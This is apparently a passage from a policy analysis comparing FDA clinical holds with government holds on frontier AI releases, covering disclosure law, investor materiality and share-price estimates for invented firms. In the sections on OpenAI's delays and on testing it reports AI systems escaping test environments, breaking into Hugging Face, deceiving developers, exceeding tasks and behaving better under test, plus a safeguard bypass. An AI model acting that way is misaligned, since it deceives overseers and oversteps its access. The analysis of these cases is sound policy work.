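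The reasons for the order were harder to establish than the order itself. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026). Officials separately told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. When the department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, Anthropic added that Amazon researchers had found the method, according to MLex (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since a model without working safeguards is more useful to a hostile army, but someone who read only the letter would not have learned about the bypass that prompted the order.

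The public also never got a full account of the terms for lifting the restriction. In a letter of 26 June that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If Anthropic had promised to consult the department before its next launch, a delay to that launch could look like the company's own decision. The same confusion arises when a drug company pauses a trial because the FDA has threatened a hold.

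Members of Congress can ask questions that the public can't. On 18 June Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick about this new use of export controls. The department has a legal basis for saying little in reply, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. This rule applies to officials, so a company can still describe its own case.

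Customers had been using both models, so Anthropic could hardly have hidden the models' disappearance. An unreleased model has no customers to notice a hold. The developer's staff would know, and so might outside testers and cloud providers, but most of them would have signed confidentiality agreements. A drug trial that stops at dozens of hospitals may at least be listed in a public registry, but no registry lists AI models still in development.

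### Which developers have shareholders to tell

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, have been listed for years.

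OpenAI is the main exception among large American developers. In June it confidentially filed draft papers for a listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to rush the listing (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference on 4 November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

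| Developer | Position in early December 2026 | Would a hold on its best model be material? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which is listed | Depends on how much of SpaceX's value investors attribute to AI |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Arguable |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Listed | Arguable at Meta, less likely at the other two |
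| OpenAI | Not listed | Probably, but it files no public reports |

The last column is based on the same reasoning as the example of the invented drug companies Solo and Legion. Anthropic sells one family of models, so losing the newest one would affect most of its business. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, but it might still have to disclose a hold if investors had bought its shares largely for its AI, or if it had promised them a launch date.

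OpenAI's position is closer to that of a private drug company. It could not lie about a hold to people buying its shares, but it could tell them in confidence and tell nobody else.

News about unlisted companies reaches the market through listed ones. Shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor, fell on a report that OpenAI might postpone its listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) counts 999 mentions of Anthropic in other companies' securities filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic listed. This is a good way to learn about contracts and investments but a poor way to learn about a hold, because an investor or supplier has to disclose a hold only if it is material to its own shareholders, which it often would not be for a company the size of Microsoft.

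### What Anthropic told investors, and when it must tell them more

Anthropic's public registration statement of 26 October devotes 90 pages to risks (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). One is that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

An investor would learn little about a particular delayed model from broad warnings of this kind. Two points in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), bear more directly on delays. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic presents slowing down at the frontier as something the whole industry must do together, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. If the first point is right, investors don't expect Anthropic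 to hold a model back for long on its own, so a long unexplained delay would contradict what they had read. If the second is right, an order that stopped Anthropic from using a new model even internally would damage the plan it presented to shareholders, so it would be hard to call the order immaterial.

The June order also limited how Anthropic could word its risk disclosures. While the order was in force, FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, argued that Anthropic would have to describe it to investors because it showed that the government could switch off the company's top product at short notice. The order was later lifted, but regulators had already restricted Anthropic's models once, so a warning that they "could" do so would no longer be enough.

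A new hold might not appear in a required report for months. Anthropic updated its registration statement with third-quarter results on 2 November (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), so its next required periodic report should be the annual report for 2026. As a newly listed company, it would have until 31 March 2027 to file that report if its financial year ends in December. Form 8-K has no item for government orders against AI models, just as it has none for clinical holds.

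Suppose Commerce told Anthropic in mid-December not to release a model the company had never mentioned publicly. Nasdaq's rule would call for prompt disclosure if the hold were material. But under federal law Anthropic could probably stay silent until March, as long as it sold no shares and said nothing misleading. Solo had to cover an ongoing trial in its quarterly report, but an AI developer usually has no reason to discuss a model before launch, so it can avoid a half-truth by not mentioning the model.

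### What Congress has proposed

In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and create a power to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | How it could delay a model | What outsiders might notice |
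|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | A planned launch that does not happen |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | The developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Nothing, if the developer has not announced that it applied |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Possibly nothing, because a limit could apply before there is a product |

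The MONITOR Act would work like the approval of a finished drug, and a refusal would resemble a complete response letter more than a clinical hold. The public would know that every advanced model on sale had passed, but not necessarily which models had failed. The regulator's written reasons would matter more under the FRONTIER Act because, without a binding standard, outsiders could not infer from an order alone which requirement the model had missed.

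Under the SAFE AI Act draft, federal employees would be closest to the evidence but probably the least able to talk about it, because the Trade Secrets Act covers them, as it does FDA staff. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

A bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have let the federal government block models and would have overridden state AI laws. The three later proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

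A regulator with the power to block a model would not necessarily have to announce its decision. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Restrepo (2026) thought could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, have mainly promised openness from developers. When they introduced the bill in July, Rep. Obernolte's office emphasised transparency and independent assessments. In a release from Rep. Trahan's office, Rep. Houchin, a supporter of the bill, cited that week's news that an OpenAI system had escaped its test environment and said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The FDA shows that a government can require detailed reports of incidents at a company while keeping its own decisions about that company confidential.

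If Congress gave a regulator the power to block AI models but didn't address publication of its orders, general law would apply. The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information would cover most test results, but it is harder to apply to an order's existence, because the order comes from the government. The FDA can rely on its IND regulation, but a new AI regulator would have no equivalent at first, and its first disclosure rule could matter as much to the public as anything in the statute. The regulator could also classify an order on national security grounds, which might prevent the developer from explaining the reasons to shareholders.

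A court could also block a release by injunction. Court orders are normally public, so this is the only kind of hold that investors would usually learn about without anyone deciding to tell them.

### Europe and the states

The European Commission already has a power close to a release hold. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make the provider's promises binding. This stage resembles the FDA's attempt to settle a problem before ordering a hold.

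Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information that they obtain under the Act. Neither Article 93 nor the article on fines obliges the Commission to publish a request. Europeans who lost a model they already used would notice, as Anthropic's customers did in June, but a provider that agreed to launch later in Europe might reveal nothing.

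California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares these state requirements with an earlier federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan.

California's law gives no official the power to stop a release. It requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. New York's law allows 72 hours. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. Californian officials could therefore know about a serious incident months before investors do.

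The definition of an incident is also narrow. In California it includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not when the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. If a developer discovers in such a test that its next model lies, and shelves the model, it probably has nothing to report. California also requires developers to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model, but only when they deploy it, so they don't have to publish one for a model they never release.

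### How OpenAI's delays came out

OpenAI voluntarily delayed its own work several times in the second half of 2026, without any known government order. It had no listed shares at the time. These delays are the best available evidence of what a developer reveals when no securities rule requires it to file a report.

| Date | Who revealed it | What the public learned | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
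| 7 August | OpenAI, to one news outlet | It was slowing Astra, a coming model, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | How long the delay would be |
| 18 August | OpenAI | It was pausing some model work | Which work |
| 28 September | *The Wall Street Journal*, then OpenAI | It had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | How far the model fell short |
| November | OpenAI | It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | What the model that prompted the pause had done online |

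OpenAI gave the August news to Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Regulation FD would not stop a listed company from doing the same, because it does not cover tips to reporters. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) covered the pause announced on 18 August, which came after OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026), so even a company that wanted to disclose it immediately could not have done so.

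In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". Investors in drug companies would be familiar with this kind of vague statement. It doesn't show when the delay would end, or how much of it was due to the break-in rather than Astra's own test results.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most instructive case because the news began with a leak. On Monday 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its tasks without checking back. Outsiders had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so the fault lay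 in the ability that was supposed to sell it.

Jain's explanation was more useful than many announcements of clinical holds because it named two specific faults. But the company's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify the required standard or how far short the model fell. "Quite" suggests a narrow failure, which is hard to reconcile with high levels of deception.

OpenAI confirmed the pause eight days after it began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, gives the dates and attributes the pause to a research model that gained limited internet access. Anyone relying on that document learned about the pause at least a month after it ended.

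The public would probably never hear of most internal delays. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it, and the company now also requires reviews before later stages. Each failed review amounts to a small private hold. Most of these holds may be as routine as the FDA questions a sponsor answers before a clinical hold becomes necessary, but outsiders can't check.

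### Evaluators with a right to publish

Drug investors have no equivalent of the outside evaluators who now work inside the leading AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

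These evaluators might be more likely to reveal the fault behind a hold than the hold itself, because their job is to judge models and safeguards, and a government order may fall outside their agreed scope. A company might also argue that the order was confidential information. That argument should be weaker at Anthropic, if "narrow" means what it appears to mean. At OpenAI, a delay could matter more than a redaction. If a hold became public only after the government lifted it, anyone who had bought shares or relied on the model's planned launch during the hold would learn of it too late.

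Readers can still learn something about redacted material. In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Anthropic had kept some examples out of the public version, but METR told readers that those examples made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Patients and shareholders would learn a lot if someone who did not work for the sponsor read an FDA hold letter and published a similar note.

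Evaluators who work with a listed company also acquire inside information, and they face the same limits as a drug company's bankers and partners. If METR were ready to publish a damaging finding, Anthropic would have a strong reason to announce it first or at the same time, since otherwise its shareholders would learn of it from METR.

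## How would share prices and reputation shape a hold on an AI release?

No listed AI developer appears to have disclosed a release hold, so estimates of how one would affect share prices have to start from clinical holds on drugs. Under plausible assumptions, a three-month hold would cut the value of a lab that depends on its newest model by about 10%, and the value of a company like Alphabet by about 3%. Such losses would push developers to prepare for government tests and to avoid failing them in public.

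### From drug companies to AI labs

| Step in the argument | Evidence or inference? |
|---|---|
| Small drug companies lose around 15% on a hold, and large ones almost nothing | Evidence, from small samples and from news of suspended trials |
| A delayed product alone can cut a share price sharply | Evidence, but from only 12 news items |
| Large companies fall less because they depend less on one product | Inference |
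| A frontier lab is as dependent on its newest model as a small drug company is on its drug | Inference, and too strong while older models still sell |
| A hold would therefore cost a lab somewhat less than 15% | Inference |

The 12 items come from Cho and colleagues, who found an average abnormal return of −11.73% on news of a delayed product. The third step is the weakest because their regression included each company's size and type, but not its number of products. If large companies' shares fall less for a reason other than having more products, such as larger cash reserves, shares in a lab worth $2 trillion might fall much less than those of a small drug company.

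### Two invented companies

Spire sells only one family of AI models. Meadow develops frontier models and also has search advertising, cloud computing and other businesses. Spire has Anthropic's market value and Meadow has Alphabet's.

Published figures for Anthropic's market value differ. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion on 3 December, with the shares at $122.14. A Chinese news flash from the same day, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), put it at $1.57 trillion, with the shares at $118.855. The two must have counted different numbers of shares. Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the listing price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, which supports the higher figure.

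InTickers' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Stock Analysis* lists Alphabet's share price as $283.82 at the end of October. With roughly 12 billion shares, the company was worth about $3.4 trillion.

Suppose the government stops Spire from releasing its newest model for three months, while the older models stay on sale. The table shows invented numbers for the three things investors have to judge, and uses a discount rate of 12% a year.

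| Consequence | Value of Spire | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| All future profits arrive three months late | $2,138 billion | 2.8% |
| Rivals permanently take customers worth 3% of future profits | $2,074 billion | 5.7% |
| Investors see a 10% chance that repeated holds will halve the company's value | $1,971 billion | 10.4% |

The first row is too high if later models still come out on schedule, and the other two could easily be too low. If the hold exposed a fault in how Spire trains all its models, customers worth 10% of profits might leave, and investors might put the chance of repeated holds at 30%. Spire would then lose 26%.

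For Meadow, assume that a quarter of its value rests on frontier models and that this quarter falls as far as Spire does.

| | Spire | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $2.2 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Delay only | 3%, or $62 billion | 0.7%, or $24 billion |
| Central case | 10%, or $229 billion | 2.6%, or $89 billion |
| Fault in the training method | 26%, or $564 billion | 6.4%, or $218 billion |

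Meadow's central loss of $89 billion is more than most drug companies are worth, but at 2.6% it is close to the 2.4% that made the batch-records hold at Solo a hard case for materiality.

A quarter may be too low an estimate of how much of Meadow's value rests on AI. *There is more to Alphabet than Google search* (Ward, 2026) points to the company's work outside AI, including undersea cables, self-driving cars and energy storage. But Alphabet's shares rose about 7% on 30 November on signs that it was catching up in AI, according to *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, so Alphabet beat the index by about 5.5 percentage points. If AI made up only a quarter of Alphabet, investors would have had to raise the value of that quarter by 22% in one day to produce that difference. They probably think that search and cloud depend on AI too. If half of Meadow's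 value rested on AI, the central estimate of its loss would double to 5.2%, or $177 billion.

Researchers might struggle to detect the fall in either company's share price. Anthropic's shares rose 10.98% on 27 November (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026) and 15.86% on the next trading day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). If Spire's daily returns had a standard deviation of 6%, a 10% fall would not be statistically significant by the usual test. Anthropic listed on 19 November, so until about September 2027 it won't have the 200 days of trading history that Cho and colleagues used.

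### What studies of AI news show

Nobody seems to have published an event study of a release hold or a delayed model. The best chance for one so far was the June order against Anthropic, but the company was not yet listed.

The nearest evidence concerns releases rather than holds. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured each company's exposure by how closely its shares moved with growth in AI use, tracked through 380 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on one platform. Around releases by frontier developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for other known factors, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had less effect.

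A hold could plausibly cost exposed companies a similar amount, but the 1.7% reflects only the part of each release that investors hadn't expected. If investors were already certain that a model would launch in March, the launch wouldn't raise prices, but a hold would remove all the value they had priced in for it.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open ones. For 30-year inflation-protected bonds, each movement was at most a tenth of a percentage point, and some of the estimates could easily be due to chance.

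Some companies lose out when a new model comes out, and a hold would delay their losses. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices around three Anthropic announcements early that year. Prices fell most around 24 February, among service vendors whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. The paper calls its result exploratory.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. It covers only five American companies, so one extreme case could account for most of the average. The industry-wide loss was 0.13% over three days.

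Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite research showing that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk, so companies can apparently limit the reaction by warning investors early. But they also report that after the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, companies began to list cyber risks whether or not they were exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting later breaches.

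Unclear rules may also lower share prices. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by type of AI risk. In one category, where heavy coverage tended to mean clearer regulation, the shares that moved most closely with the news earned about 0.5% a month more than those that moved least. This fits the idea that investors want extra return for holding shares that suffer when the rules become unclear. If so, a hold under a known standard should cost a developer less than one that looks arbitrary. The study found no such pattern across all kinds of AI risk, so this reading is tentative.

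### Cloud and chip companies

A hold on Spire would affect other companies through its contracts, its shareholders and the general mood about AI. Anthropic has committed, through leases and other deals, to spend $900 billion on computing, $70 billion of it within a year (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Suppose Spire has the same commitments, and a hold makes investors expect its suppliers to receive 5% less. Investors would then expect the suppliers to lose $45 billion of sales and, at a 30% margin, $13.5 billion of profit.

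Shareholders could lose more. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* that Google and the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC were among the cornerstone investors in Anthropic's listing. A company that owned 10% of Spire would lose $23 billion in the central case.

Investor sentiment could matter most. If cloud and chip companies were worth $15 trillion together, a 1% fall because investors expected holds at other labs would be a loss of $150 billion. Chip shares rose alongside Anthropic's on 27 November, but so did the whole market.

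Rivals might gain, as KalVista did when the FDA stopped Pharvaris's trials. Google could gain as Anthropic's competitor and lose as its part owner. Amazon's interests were even more mixed in June. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, supplied its cloud computing and raised the security concerns that led to the order, and that the shutdown then affected Amazon's own cloud business.

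These links make it harder to measure a hold's effect on a company's share price. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that if bad news at Intel lifts its rival AMD, an industry index containing AMD gives a distorted baseline for Intel. A researcher who compared Spire with an index of AI shares would understate its fall if the hold had also pulled the index down, and overstate it if rivals' gains had pushed the index up.

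### Why a public cost could help

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the standard account of why approval rules change behaviour. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go further. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. The company also behaves well with its current product because the same officials will judge its next one.

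The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that drug companies must comply to reach the market at all, whereas technology companies can treat fines as a budget item.

All of this would work even if holds were secret, because a hidden hold also delays sales. In Spire's central case, delay and lost customers cost $126 billion, and investors' doubts about future holds cost another $104 billion. Investors might never have those doubts if the hold were secret. Publicity therefore nearly doubles what Spire stands to lose, which gives its board a stronger reason to fix problems before the government's tests.

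Public disclosure also lets shareholders monitor safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. Their own findings show that investors need more disclosure about AI too. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that half were of a type the company never disclosed. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, but only 2% of those that harmed society more widely, such as by damaging the supply of reliable news.

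They suggest that public authorities could make such harms matter to investors by holding companies to account. A public hold would do that immediately. But shareholders would then want the company to avoid holds, which would mean avoiding harm only if the government's tests were good.

### Why it could backfire

A developer that expects a public hold may avoid optional tests that could find faults. If such a test has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would lead to a hold, the expected loss to Spire's shareholders is about $11 billion, far more than any test costs. The government could make the test compulsory and refuse release without it, as the FDA does with animal toxicology, but it would also need to run or watch some of the tests itself. Compulsory testing works for drugs partly because others can see the trials. Carpenter and Ezell warn that AI developers are reluctant to share information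 and may not even document their internal tests. A model may also behave better when it is being tested.

Developers could also keep bad results from outside evaluators. An evaluator with the right to publish can tell readers that something is missing, as METR did in its review of Anthropic. A regulator can treat missing information as grounds for a hold, as the FDA already does when it stops trials because it knows too little to judge the risks.

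Internal-only use is harder to prevent. Spire could avoid the test by using the model for its own research and never seeking to release it. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug poses little danger if it is never sold, while someone could steal an unreleased AI model from its developer. They consider requiring approval for large training runs, and suggest that data centres could help to detect them. Money also limits how long a lab can keep its best model to itself, because a company with $900 billion of computing to pay for needs something new to sell.

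Losses of this size would attract lobbying. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also fears that governments would use holds to punish companies they dislike. Secrecy would make that easier, since outsiders can't compare how the government treats two companies unless they know about both holds. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large companies can survive delays that start-ups could not. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would spare most start-ups for now, though Carpenter and Ezell note that cheaper training could let many smaller developers build such models.

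Officials may also avoid a public order by asking quietly. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that they spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat. The letter came only after that. Cato mentions a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that reportedly followed a White House request, with no order. A law could treat any request backed by a threat as a hold and require officials to log other requests for Congress, though some would still make requests by phone and not record them.

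A hold could also create opportunities for insider trading. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the warning in June came from Amazon's chief executive. From 1 p.m. until the market closed at 4 p.m., people in the government and at Anthropic knew that the models might disappear while Amazon's shares were still trading. There is no public sign that anyone traded on this, but Anthropic is now listed too. Cho and colleagues found that when the FDA rejected drugs, shares fell 1.9% in the two days before the news and 10.4% over the event date and the day after. A leak that moved Spire's shares by 1.9% would change its market value by $42 billion before ordinary shareholders heard anything. Insider trading law covers federal officials as well as executives, but publishing the order within minutes would protect investors better than prosecuting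 people afterwards.

### Where the drug comparison breaks down

Solo has nothing on sale, so a hold stops its whole business. Spire keeps earning money from its older models unless the government also withdraws them, as it effectively did in June.

A model also ages much faster than a drug. A company may sell a successful drug for ten years, while developers replace their best models within months. If a model would have been Spire's best for six months, a three-month hold uses up half of that time, and a longer one may lead Spire to skip the model and release its successor. A hold on a model therefore matters less to the company's value than a hold on a drug, but it may destroy almost all of that model's value.

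Investors would have little evidence for predicting how a hold on an AI release would end. For drugs, regulators have decades of data on risks such as liver damage, and the FDA lifted about 80% of the holds in one sample. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to many AI risks. They also point out that developers can modify a model after testing, so it may be unclear whether a hold covers the new version. Shareholders who don't know what a hold covers tend to assume the worst, as Pharvaris's seem to have done. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval rules for frontier AI but recommends preparatory steps before the government applies those rules.

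Explaining a hold is also riskier for an AI company than for a drug company. Describing how somebody got past a model's safeguards, which was the problem in June, could help the next attacker, whereas reporting that a drug damaged a patient's liver creates no similar risk. Even disclosing that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw might show rivals and criminals where to look.

Finally, a hold may make some buyers think more highly of a model. A government that holds back a model for its hacking ability confirms that the model is very good at hacking, and a lab might advertise this. Drug companies' shares get no similar lift from an FDA hold. If the hold led investors to value Spire 5% more highly, the central fall would shrink from 10% to 6%, or $131 billion. A hold for deception or disobedience would bring no such benefit, so whether the shares rise or fall could depend on the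 reason for the order.

### Four ways to disclose a hold

Suppose the government stops Spire's model on 1 March and lets it out on 1 June.

| Design | When would investors learn of it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret hold, with company disclosure as for drugs | When Spire chooses or has to speak, perhaps in its quarterly report in early May | Spire picks the words, and an unlisted lab can stay silent |
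| Immediate public notice without reasons | 1 March | Investors have to guess the reason |
| Publication after a fixed delay, here 60 days | 30 April | Insiders know for two months |
| Publication on release | 1 June | Models that never come out leave no record |

Keeping a hold secret unless the company discloses it protects dangerous details best, and Spire could fix a small fault without frightening anyone. But the lab would control the only public account of the hold, as drug companies do with clinical holds.

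An immediate notice treats listed and unlisted labs alike and leaves almost no time for insider trading. But a notice without details would leave people guessing about the hold. Cato complained of the summer's interventions that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release", and such a notice would lead to the same complaint each time. It might also turn every hold into free publicity for a powerful model.

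A fixed 60-day delay before a hold is published gives officials time to remove dangerous details and the lab time to repair the fault, so readers could learn about the problem and the solution together. The rule should say that a listed lab must still tell investors earlier if securities law requires it. Investors who knew about the delay might treat any late launch as a secret hold, even when the lab was merely behind schedule.

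Publishing the reasons for a hold when the model is released would help users, who would learn what had been wrong with the product they were using. The FDA began in the same way in July 2025, when it published rejection letters only for drugs it had since approved. This approach leaves out products that are never released. That gap is more serious for AI, because a lab could abandon the model or keep using it internally, and the worst cases would go unpublished.

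The best arrangement is probably to disclose the basic facts at once and the reasons later. The government would first announce the hold, its date, the products it covers and whether the cause is a fault in the model or a dangerous ability. It would publish its reasons when the model came out or after 60 days, whichever came first, and a reader with security clearance would check anything it left out. Stating the cause would give criminals a little information, and a hold for a dangerous ability would still suggest that the lab's technology is advanced. But shareholders would no longer have to guess whether the model was faulty, and officials would have to put a reason on record while they could still be asked about it.
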